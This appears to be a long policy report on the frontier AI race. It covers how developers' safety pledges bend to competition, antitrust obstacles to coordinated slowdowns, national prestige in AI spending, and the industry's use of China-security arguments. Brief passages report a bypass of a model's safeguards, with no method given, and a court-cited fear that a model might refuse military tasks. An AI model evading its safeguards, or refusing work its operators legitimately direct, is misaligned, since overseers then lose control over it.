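Anthropic loosened the policy several times. From October 2024 it reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Obsolete reports that in May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without defining the fourth in as much detail as it had promised in 2023.

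In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* relies more on openness. Anthropic promises to publish risk reports on its models, with some redactions, and aims to have independent outsiders review them.

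GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. But GovAI also worries that other developers will use the change in Anthropic's policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Anthropic later warned investors that the safety measures it had kept "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints," according to Hürriyet Daily News.

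Other developers have made their promises conditional too. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Google DeepMind said in February 2025 that its use of its safety protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

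Meta's promise depends less directly on what rivals do. In February 2025 it promised to stop developing any model that posed a critical risk Meta could not reduce. But it based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a rival's model already made the same outcome possible, Meta's model might not cross the threshold.

A company can reasonably argue that it should be allowed to lower its standards when a rival does, because its restraint prevents much less harm once another company has released a dangerous capability. But if every developer may do this, the least careful one can end up setting the standard for all of them.

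OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and start helping it. Anthropic would presumably say that it is such a project, but OpenAI could answer that nobody is close enough yet.

### Why an agreement is hard to make

Companies that agreed to slow down would need to check on each other. A missed release date is easy to see, but a developer can train a model in private and use it for its own research. Inspectors could measure a data centre's electricity use and count its chips, but they would find it harder to tell whether those chips were training a new model or answering customers. They would also have to check whether the company had found better algorithms, which might speed up progress without extra chips. An inspector with enough access to settle these questions would learn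 the company's most valuable secrets, so rivals could not inspect each other directly.

Outside evaluators who work inside a company and report on it could ease this problem. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept such evaluators even if its rivals do not.

The more developers an agreement includes, the harder it is to enforce, but any left out have time to catch up. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models four months behind the leaders' models, so if outsiders kept up their pace, a shared pause of much more than four months could let them overtake the leaders. Members might accept slower releases for longer than a complete stop, since they would still be improving.

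Competition law is another obstacle to companies agreeing to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact between rivals to delay new products might well break this law. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and the companies settled. The European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million in 2021 for colluding to limit the development of cleaner diesel technology.

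AI developers would argue that their agreement protected the public, whereas those carmakers had harmed it. American courts may not accept that defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger public safety.

The government could remove much of the legal risk. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement, and Congress can exempt it from competition law. If Congress imposed a slower pace, the companies would not need to agree on one. The Defense Production Act also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against competition lawsuits. But such an agreement must serve national defence, which the act defines broadly, so companies might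 need a security argument to slow down together.

An agreement to share safety test results would do much less to slow the race than an agreement on release dates, but it would also carry much less legal risk, because each company could still decide what to build and when to sell it.

### A cartel of states and firms

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a deal that includes both governments and companies. They think ordinary arms control would fail because AI is in a "dead zone", where civilian and military uses look alike and both sectors depend on the technology. A state could disguise a military project as a civilian one, and inspections intrusive enough to catch it would also expose industrial secrets and military weaknesses.

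Vaynman and Volpe therefore want the leading states and companies to form an "AI cartel" to set standards for putting AI into weapons. Members might require military systems to use distinct hardware, particular safety procedures or watermarks that others can check. Rivals could then see more clearly which systems were military, would have less reason to deceive one another, and could still agree to mutual restraint later. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, since governments might pay more for approved systems, exclude other suppliers from valuable markets, and help members pay for compliance.

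The proposed cartel deals with part of the coordination problem. Governments can shut a cheating company out of their markets, which its rivals cannot do, and they can change competition law. But Vaynman and Volpe designed the cartel to separate military from civilian AI. OpenAI and Google could follow all its rules and still race each other to release a better model for ordinary customers.

A cartel could try to limit the pace of civilian development too, but it would need to offer much stronger rewards. Government contracts are too small a part of Anthropic's business to make up for a large loss of commercial revenue. Access to chips, electricity or the American market would be a stronger incentive. A cartel that controlled that access could also protect its members from new competitors and raise prices, which is one reason competition law exists.

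### Do customers reward caution?

Reliability and trust also attract customers. Anthropic told investors that it believes "the market will reward" reliable, trustworthy and secure AI, Wang and Soni report, but it said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. It did not disclose its spending on safety research, though it had said earlier that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety.

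Businesses will pay for a model that does not leak their data, delete their files or invent legal citations. A developer that spends an extra month fixing such faults may keep more customers than it loses by waiting. Protection against a catastrophe is much harder to sell, because most of the people it would protect are not customers, and a buyer cannot easily check whether an extra month of testing made a catastrophe less likely.

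A company that slows down at its own expense also remains exposed to other companies' accidents. Boston 25 News quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation.

A company can sometimes be cautious where its customers will barely notice. Anthropic, for example, postponed a training run over security concerns, and OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026. But Anthropic released Opus 5.5 only ten days after Amodei called for a slower pace.

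## How much does national prestige add?

A government may want its country to lead in AI for prestige, meaning its standing with other states and its own public, valued apart from any military or economic use. Prestige probably does little to speed up frontier AI through government spending, because government AI budgets are tiny compared with those of the leading companies. It may matter more by making politicians who are proud of those companies reluctant to restrain them.

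Prestige is easy to confuse with security and economic independence because one project can serve all three. If a government had to keep an excellent national AI model secret, its armed forces would still find it useful, and so would ministries that feared losing access to American models. But the secret model would not win the government any admiration.

### Why states pay for admiration

Much of the theory about prestige comes from research on nuclear weapons. Sagan (1996), in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, compared three explanations. Under the security model, a state builds the bomb because it faces a military threat it cannot otherwise meet. Under the domestic politics model, it does so because laboratories, officers or politicians at home benefit. Under the norms model, the bomb is a symbol of a modern state, much like a flag, an airline or an Olympic team. Sagan argues that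 governments founded Air Malawi and Royal Nepal Airlines because their leaders believed a modern state must have an airline, even if it makes no economic sense.

France is one of his main examples of a state that wanted the bomb for its standing. It began secret weapons research in December 1954 and funded a prototype in May 1955, before the Suez crisis of 1956, which is usually given as its reason for building the bomb. In that crisis, American and Soviet pressure forced France to withdraw from Egypt. Britain had to withdraw too, even though it already had the bomb.

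Other scholars give security more weight. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* compares several countries and finds that politics and norms matter, but that security concerns shape both. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly argue that states compete over AI to protect their interests rather than out of a desire for dominance.

In *The Price of Prestige*, Gilady applies an idea from the economist Thorstein Veblen to state spending. A higher price usually reduces demand, but it can make a luxury handbag more desirable because fewer people can afford it. Gilady thinks governments buy some weapons, space programmes and foreign aid for the same reason.

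Such purchases lose their appeal when too many countries can afford them. In 1990 the three largest contributors to United Nations peacekeeping were Canada, Finland and Austria. By 2018 they were Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Rwanda, according to a review of Gilady's book from the Independent Institute. Gilady argues that peacekeeping had become too cheap to set a country apart. The reviewer objects that her theory is hard to use for prediction because she says little about why some states seek prestige and others do not.

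A state at the top may also spend heavily to stay there. The Yongle emperor of China took the throne from his nephew in a civil war, so his right to rule was in doubt. From 1405 he sent enormous fleets into the Indian Ocean to get foreign rulers to acknowledge him as their superior, and as many as 48 states did. The first fleet carried about 26,000 soldiers. Chinese merchants already traded in many of the ports, so the fleets were not exploring, and they did nothing about the nomads who threatened the northern border. His successors, who had inherited the throne legitimately, sent only one more fleet.

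President John F. Kennedy's Moon programme, which followed a run of Soviet firsts in space, also sought national prestige. If AI follows this pattern, a leading state will spend most on prestige just after a rival has embarrassed it and lose interest once its rank seems safe.

### What to look for

A government that wants prestige from AI is likely to prefer achievements that everyone can see, such as building the first AGI or topping a ranking, over getting hospitals and factories to use AI. It is also likely to react strongly to a rival's public success, even when the rival's new capability is modest, and to build national models that would be of little use in a war.

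These signs only suggest that prestige plays a role. Investors also react to a rival's success, because they fear losing money. A country with no military reason to build a model may still want one that no foreign government can switch off.

### American dominance

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the White House compares AI to the space race and calls for global dominance, which sounds like a bid for prestige. But it also argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. The Harvard Kennedy School reports that Trump's preamble called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

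The policies look less like a pursuit of prestige than the language does. The White House wants America to have the most powerful AI systems, but it also says in *America's AI Action Plan* that growth, jobs and scientific advances come from using the technology. Most of the plan's proposals concern permits, the electricity grid, adoption and exports. It sets no deadline for AGI and proposes no public feat comparable to a Moon landing.

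David Sacks, then Trump's main adviser on AI, said that winning the race means the world "runs on the American technology stack", Transformer reports. That goal is mostly about market share. Trump also let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, which earns money for an American company but helps Chinese developers catch up. A president who cared most about the size of America's lead would probably have blocked the sales, although Sacks argues that they discourage China from building its own chips.

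Governments can make grand comparisons for AI programs with relatively small budgets. Trump's order creating the Genesis Mission for AI in science likened its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. The Energy Department then announced $320 million for it, which would cover three days of Anthropic's computing costs at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is the best test of how Americans react to a rival's success. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, had received far less attention when it came out a month earlier. R1 was better at reasoning, but part of the shock came from publicity, as one would expect if prestige mattered. Some of the alarm was also financial. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value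 in a day because investors feared that cheap models would need fewer chips.

The government responded mostly with statements and did not start a large public programme to beat DeepSeek. Sacks said R1 showed that Trump had been right to revoke President Biden's executive order on AI, which Sacks thought had held American companies back. But Trump revoked that order on the day DeepSeek released R1, so Sacks was using the model to defend a decision Trump had already made.

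### How Chinese officials talk about AI

Some Chinese official statements are about national rank, such as the State Council's 2017 goal of leading the world in AI innovation by 2030. The state's stake in DeepSeek is also consistent with the government wanting a national champion.

Most of the official language is more practical. Transformer cites an article in the *People's Daily*, a state newspaper, in which China's main economic planning agency compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford University, told Transformer that Americans tell a heroic story about AGI, in which one laboratory reaches a new era. He does not see that "epic, messianic narrative" in most Chinese discussion.

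China pursues prestige in other areas. It has sent people into space, acquired aircraft carriers and set out to win football's World Cup by 2050. But its AI+ Initiative is mainly about adoption, and in public Beijing seems more interested in spreading AI through the economy than in showing it off. Officials may speak differently in private, and they may avoid boasting because it could bring tighter American export controls.

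### South Korea's national team

South Korea's government launched a national AI model project in June 2025 with a target of at least 95% of the performance of leading frontier models, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. South Korea has military reasons to care about AI, because it has no nuclear weapons and faces a nuclear-armed neighbour. But the strategic case for racing cannot explain the project, because that case is about being first and the target does not require South Korea to match the leaders.

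Prestige is plainly part of South Korea's AI project. The government wants the country to become one of the world's top three AI powers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't starts process to pick 1 more contender* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026) notes that many Koreans call the competition between developers the selection of a "national team". National identity matters too. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes Korean efforts to build language models that reflect the country's own view of its history.

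The ministry in charge also requires developers to train their models from scratch. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for fine-tuning foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. If the ministry had wanted only useful software, it would have judged Naver's model by how well it worked.

Fear of dependence could explain that rule almost as well as pride could. No one can take back an open-weight model once a company has downloaded it, so Naver's approach would have given South Korea some independence. But a developer that only adapts foreign models depends on foreign companies to release new ones, and Beijing has considered restricting exports of its best models.

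The ministry's decision in August 2026 to eliminate Motif Technologies, a start-up, is better evidence of its priorities. Motif's model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, ranking tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026). A government that cared mainly about rankings would have kept Motif, but the ministry eliminated it because other models were easier to use and apply. The index counted for only 25 of the evaluation's 100 points, while expert and user opinions counted for 60. The scores were close, however, so the decision was not a strong rejection of prestige, and in the same announcement the vice-minister described South Korea as the third AI power.

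*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry now plans a separate programme to build a frontier model, starting in March 2027 with 4.7 trillion won. Gilady's theory offers one explanation, since an ordinary national model impresses people less once many countries have one. The timing suggests a more practical motive. The ministry was reviewing plans for frontier models by August, two months after Washington gave every American ally a reason to want its own by barring foreigners from Anthropic's best systems.

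### The Emirates and other middle powers

The United Arab Emirates puts more weight on being first. Its government wants to become the world's first fully AI-native government by 2027, with help from Microsoft, according to *Sovereign AI* (2025). This goal blurs the distinction between visible firsts and useful adoption, because the first is adoption itself. Relying on Microsoft does little for the country's independence, so the government is probably seeking admiration as well as better public services.

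Abu Dhabi has also paid for its own models. Its Technology Innovation Institute released Falcon in 2023, and an early version briefly led a popular ranking of open models. The largest version took about 7 million chip-hours to train, which would have cost about $14 million at $2 an hour. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, built on an Alibaba model. South Korea's rule against fine-tuning foreign models would have excluded K2 Think. By August 2026 Motif's model ranked above every Emirati model.

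Other countries give mostly practical reasons for such spending. Al Majalla's *Why the race to AI dominance has echoes of the Cold War* (2026) says middle powers hope to keep data secure, send less money abroad and gain leverage over Washington and Beijing. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) likewise attributes the effort to economic gain, competitive advantage and national power.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* describes Canada's public investment in computing as partly a way to signal that the country is a recognised peer in the global market. It also relays a warning that "sovereign" products can let governments appear independent while they still depend on American companies. A government that buys one of these products and gains little control probably either wanted to look independent or misunderstood what it was buying.

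### How far these budgets move the frontier

The next table compares public programmes with Anthropic's computing costs, which ran at about $40 billion a year, or $110 million a day, in the third quarter of 2026. It converts the Korean figures at 1,400 won to the dollar. India is the only country listed that has nuclear weapons.

| Programme | Public money | Days of Anthropic's computing costs |
|---|---|---|
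| South Korea, chips for three teams, second half of 2026 | $86 million | Less than 1 |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.1 billion | 10 |
| Canada, AI computing, 2024 budget | $1.4 billion | 13 |
| South Korea, planned frontier programme | $3.4 billion | 31 |

Anthropic's costs include running its models for customers as well as training them, so the table overstates the cost of a new frontier model. But most of these programmes will spread their money over several years, and the Indian and Canadian ones fund much more than training one large model.

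South Korea's chip support for three AI teams comes to about 120 billion won over six months, or 40 billion won each, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*. The announcement mentions about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which could be the total or the number for each team. The support works out at about $6.50 an hour per chip if each team gets 1,000 and nearly $20 if they share them, so 1,000 each is much more likely.

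A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. A team running 1,000 of them at 40% of that speed for six months would perform about 1.4 × 10^25 operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 to train GPT-4 and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025. A Korean team's public allowance would therefore provide less computation than OpenAI used for GPT-4 and about a thirty-fifth of what xAI used for Grok 4.

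Korean developers can add their own chips, and better methods let them do far more with the same computing power than OpenAI could in 2023. Motif reached tenth place with a small research staff. But a country can reach tenth place without speeding up the leaders. OpenAI and Google have much more reason to worry about each other, or about cheap Chinese models, than about a Korean one.

The Gulf states have enough money to matter more. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates plan to invest over £100 billion in AI, according to Al Majalla. The four big American technology companies spend that much in about nine weeks, but it would be a large sum for a single frontier developer. If the rulers behind Gulf funds such as MGX buy stakes in American developers partly to win admiration, the desire for prestige helps to fund frontier AI development. Anthropic's record share sale in November suggests that other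 investors would replace much of that money.

### Pride and regulation

National pride can help frontier developers even without public money, by making politicians reluctant to restrain them. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that talk of a race has made light regulation look like a patriotic duty. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, and the ban's supporters warned that America would otherwise lose the race to China.

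Some of these arguments do not mention the military. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for the most powerful models warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI", Transformer reports. Someone who trusts nuclear deterrence completely may still hate the idea of China taking the lead. Prestige could therefore keep AI development fast after the strategic case had weakened. A law that delayed every major release by three months would affect the pace much more than South Korea's entire programme, so politicians' refusal to pass one could matter more than any national budget.

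But pride is hard to separate from other motives. When Trump refused to slow AI development in September 2026, he may also have been thinking of growth, jobs and the stock market. Campaign money gives politicians another reason not to slow it. A political fund backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry.

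National prestige does not always prevent governments from regulating AI. The US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban on state AI regulation. The US government also restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of the most admired American models. South Korea brought a general AI law into force in January 2026 while pursuing a place among the top three AI countries. However, that law did little to challenge national pride, because its extra safety duties begin at 10^26 training operations, about seven times what a team could perform in six months with its public chips.

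Prestige may also depend on the military case for racing. Kennedy cared about Soviet firsts in space because he thought other countries would see them as signs of which system was stronger. If governments came to believe that AGI could not overturn nuclear deterrence, being first to build it might impress them less. Some of the prestige would probably survive, because AGI would still impress people in other ways, such as by producing new medicines or mathematical proofs.

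### Winning respect through restraint

Countries can also gain standing by holding back. Sagan points out that nuclear tests were prestigious in the 1960s but looked irresponsible by the 1990s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had made membership a mark of respectability, which he argues helped persuade Ukraine to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory. Britain gained some similar standing in AI by hosting the first global summit on AI safety in 2023, which both the United States and China attended.

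Sagan also stresses that such norms spread only when powerful states support them. The United States has given AI safety uneven support. Abiri recalls that at the 2025 Paris summit, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Hosting a summit may also lose its value, as peacekeeping did, now that South Korea, France and India have each hosted one.

Restraining a leading developer would be a much larger sacrifice, and so by Gilady's logic more impressive. Only the United States and China could do this. An American president would first have to believe that other countries would admire the decision rather than conclude that China had pulled ahead.

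## What would companies lose if governments dropped the security argument?

If governments stopped treating fast AI development as a matter of national security, American AI companies would lose one of their best arguments against regulation. The loss of practical help would be smaller, because jobs and growth also justify most of what they ask for. They might even gain some freedom, since the US government used security powers in 2026 to hold back their newest models.

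Officials and companies use "national security" both for the strategic case for developing AI faster and for the worry that hostile states, criminals or terrorists might misuse existing AI, which is a reason to restrict models. A government that trusted nuclear deterrence could drop the strategic case and still fear misuse, as Fearon does.

### How companies use the race with China

In March 2025 OpenAI sent the White House 15 pages of proposals for its AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, asked for help with state laws, export controls, copyright, infrastructure and government purchasing. He cited competition with China as a reason for all five.

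He argued that state AI laws benefit China because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. He warned that if America was slow to build data centres, hundreds of billions of dollars would flow to projects backed by the Chinese Communist Party. But he also promised hundreds of thousands of jobs and a modern electricity grid, so OpenAI already had an economic argument for some of the same requests.

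Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* points out that OpenAI and Meta both cited the Chinese company DeepSeek in support of policies they had sought before it became well known. Lehane wrote that DeepSeek's R1 was no better than several American models, but he thought it mattered as a sign of how close the competition had become.

Companies were making this kind of argument years before ChatGPT. In 2018, according to Transformer, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors. His argument did not depend on AGI or a decisive military advantage, so companies could keep making it if the strategic case weakened.

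The industry used the same argument in 2024 against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. The bill would have required developers to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million, and to write safety plans for them. Andreessen Horowitz paid for the website that carried the warning about China and a call for Californians to contact their representatives.

The legislature passed the bill anyway. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed it, mainly because it singled out models for their size and cost rather than for how people used them. The warning about China may have had little to do with the veto. A year later Newsom signed a milder law by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

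### Company money in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future, the political fund that Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz back, opposes policies that it says "enable China to gain global AI superiority". It had raised $125 million, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary in June 2026.

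Other industry money went to the opposing side. Public First, which supports candidates who want stricter AI regulation, spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Scripps News reports that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million Public First Action raised.

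Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, and Public First backed 17, of whom 10 won. These win rates are not very informative, because Leading the Future gave money to plenty of candidates in safe seats, many of whom had hardly any record on AI. Its winning candidates also did not always support its positions. It spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now governor-elect of Florida, who later supported state AI regulation.

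The fund did not make AI popular either. In an NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Wiener won a seat in the House of Representatives. OpenAI employees objected so strongly after the Bores race that Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation. But a lobby that wants to prevent regulation doesn't need most voters to agree with it because, as NDTV Profit points out, stopping a bill in Congress is much easier than passing one.

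### Sales pitch or belief?

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a New Yorker report that Transformer cites. Other advocates have also benefited from the race. Alexandr Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as America on AI, and his company, Scale AI, won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that now manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

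But a sales pitch does not explain the Biden administration's behaviour. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the administration imposed broad controls on chip sales to China. One of the officials behind them, Jason Matheny, had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford. Nvidia lost a large market because of the controls, so they did not benefit the whole industry. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials came back to China.

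These officials had some connections to the industry. Several had worked at CSET, which received funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that once gave OpenAI $30 million. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main funder. But it makes these grants because it worries about global catastrophes, so the connection is weak evidence that the officials were repeating a company's pitch.

Trump's advisers mostly see the race as the one for market share that David Sacks described. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Learning that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI would give people with this view little reason to change course.

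Companies also disagree about how to win. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports, and Amodei has warned that China could overtake America economically and militarily if it builds powerful AI first. Nvidia calls the controls "misguided" and says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Each company supports the policy that suits its business. Nvidia sells chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese models that run on them.

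Amodei said in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. That is a reason to think the company's position is sincere. Nvidia would make money if the government adopted its view, which makes its sincerity harder to judge but doesn't make the view wrong.

### What else justifies government help?

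The table assumes the US government stops believing in the strategic case but keeps its ordinary military concerns. The last two columns are judgements.

| Policy | Reasons besides security | Would jobs and growth be enough? | Effect on the pace of losing the strategic case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre permits and power | Construction work, tax revenue, a better grid | Mostly, but local opposition is growing | Moderate slowdown if projects wait longer for power |
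| Limits on state AI laws | Lower compliance costs, one national market | Not for a ban without federal rules | Small now, large if a state required approval before release |
| Government purchasing | Better public services | Yes, for civilian agencies | Very small |
| Freedom to train on copyrighted work | Research, cheaper AI products | Probably | Small unless courts award enormous damages |
| Chip export controls | Protection from Chinese competitors | No, because exports also create jobs and growth | Faster development in China, unclear in America |

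**Permits and power.** Lehane proposed a national programme to build transmission lines, which can take ten years or more. He also suggested exempting AI projects from some environmental reviews through "a national security waiver", and he wanted the government to use the Defense Production Act to give data centres priority for gas turbines and transformers.

Governments can justify building power lines by economic growth alone, but the waiver and the queue-jumping both need a security reason. The Defense Production Act would also help less than it seems to, because a priority order produces no extra turbines. It gives a data centre the turbine that another customer had ordered, and that customer waits longer. AI companies would gain from this even if the country had no more electricity overall.

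Local governments often decide whether a data centre can go ahead, and talk of competition with China has not persuaded all of them. In November 2026, 43 cities voted to restrict data-centre development. A company that wants to build in one of them probably needs to offer cheaper electricity, less noise or more tax revenue. That negotiation would not change much if the federal government stopped talking about a race with China.

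Companies still have no federal law that overrides state AI laws, despite years of warnings about China. Supporters of a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation cut it to five years and limited it to states that wanted federal broadband grants, but the Senate still rejected it, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *It’s Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*. Its supporters then failed to add a ban to the annual defence bill.

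Roll Call's *What to watch from Trump’s national AI standard* (2026) explains that Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to sue states over burdensome AI laws, but that only Congress can override those laws outright. The pressure may still have had an effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI.

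The industry also has an economic argument for overriding state laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that doing so would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the group's own assumptions.

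Neither argument has persuaded Congress to ban state AI laws without replacing them, so companies would lose an argument that was already failing. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, pairs limits on state laws with federal rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed letting states keep any law that protects people better than the federal one.

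**Government purchasing.** OpenAI complained that security approval for software sold to federal agencies takes 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in the private sector. Faster approval would make sense even without a race, because civil servants would still benefit from good software. Lehane also asked the government to pay for custom models for classified work that has no commercial market. The armed forces would probably still want some of these models, for example to analyse satellite images. Federal purchases are so small compared with Anthropic's other revenue that losing them would barely affect the pace of AI development.

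**Copyright.** The White House said in March 2026 that it did not think training AI on copyrighted material broke the law, but it preferred to let the courts decide, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. American courts judge fair use mainly on four factors, which don't include competition with China: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, the amount copied and the harm to the work's market.

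In June 2025 two federal judges in California found that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. One of them, Vince Chhabria, dismissed the idea that rulings against AI companies would stop the technology, because he expected companies that stood to earn billions to find a way to pay authors. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, about two weeks of its computing costs in late 2026.

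Losing a major copyright case could cost far more. The law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully copies, so the maximum for a million books would be $150 billion. Congress could protect companies from such damages, and the China argument would help persuade it to. But Congress could also act because the industry supports a large part of the stock market.

**Chip export controls.** Of the five policies, these controls depend most on the security argument, because selling chips abroad brings in money and supports American jobs. But some security reasons for them would remain without the strategic case. A government that trusted its nuclear deterrent could still want to keep good chips out of Chinese drones and surveillance systems. In November 2026, members of both parties pushed for stricter controls in the year-end defence bill, amid allegations that a large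 Nvidia customer in Singapore had helped supply restricted chips to China (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

If the government relaxed the controls, Chinese developers could train larger models. American development could speed up or slow down. Stronger Chinese competition might push OpenAI and Anthropic to move faster, but chip factories cannot expand quickly, so every chip sold to China might leave one fewer for an American data centre.

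### When security slows companies down

In a June 2026 letter to Anthropic, the US government cited national security powers to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order barred foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using the models. Anthropic understood the government's concern to be that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the method had exposed only minor software flaws that other companies' models could also find.

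The restrictions lasted 18 days. The government first allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5, then lifted the remaining restrictions. In return, Anthropic promised to give federal testers its future models before release. It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of attacks on a model's safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

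OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-5.6. On 2 June Trump had created a voluntary scheme that let developers give the government a new model up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. At the government's request, OpenAI went further and released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 partners at first. Officials approved access one customer at a time, according to The Next Web (2026). The Commerce Department cleared a wide release in early July, less than two weeks after the preview began. OpenAI said this process should not become "the long-term default".

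These episodes delayed releases by two or three weeks, which had little effect on the pace of AI development. Even a fixed 30-day review of every model would not lengthen the time between releases if developers kept training during the review, because each model would reach customers the same month late.

Reviews could slow development much more if officials often refused approval or took longer over each new generation of models. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop all new frontier releases. The company had an interest in saying so, but nobody has yet built a model whose safeguards cannot be bypassed. Barring foreign employees from using the newest models could slow development even more than delaying a release, because many AI researchers in America are not citizens and use these models in their work.

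The Pentagon's supply-chain label is another kind of security restriction. The appeals judges who upheld it in September accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions, but said its actions mattered rather than its motives. They thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse military tasks, because Anthropic can build limits into the model, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon stop contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but doesn't cover the rest of the federal government.

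If officials stopped expecting AGI to decide wars, they might care less about whether Anthropic accepts every military use and be less alarmed when a Chinese engineer gains access to an American model. But they would still have reason to worry about hackers. Business Standard's *OpenAI gets US govt's approval for broad rollout of advanced GPT-5.6 model* reports that early access is meant to find threats ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse. Dropping the strategic case would therefore loosen these restrictions only somewhat.

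Officials would need new legal powers to block a dangerous model if they dropped the security argument altogether. They used export controls against Anthropic because no law gives them a general power to block such a model. Anthropic says it would support such a power if the process for using it were transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

### Regulation without the China objection

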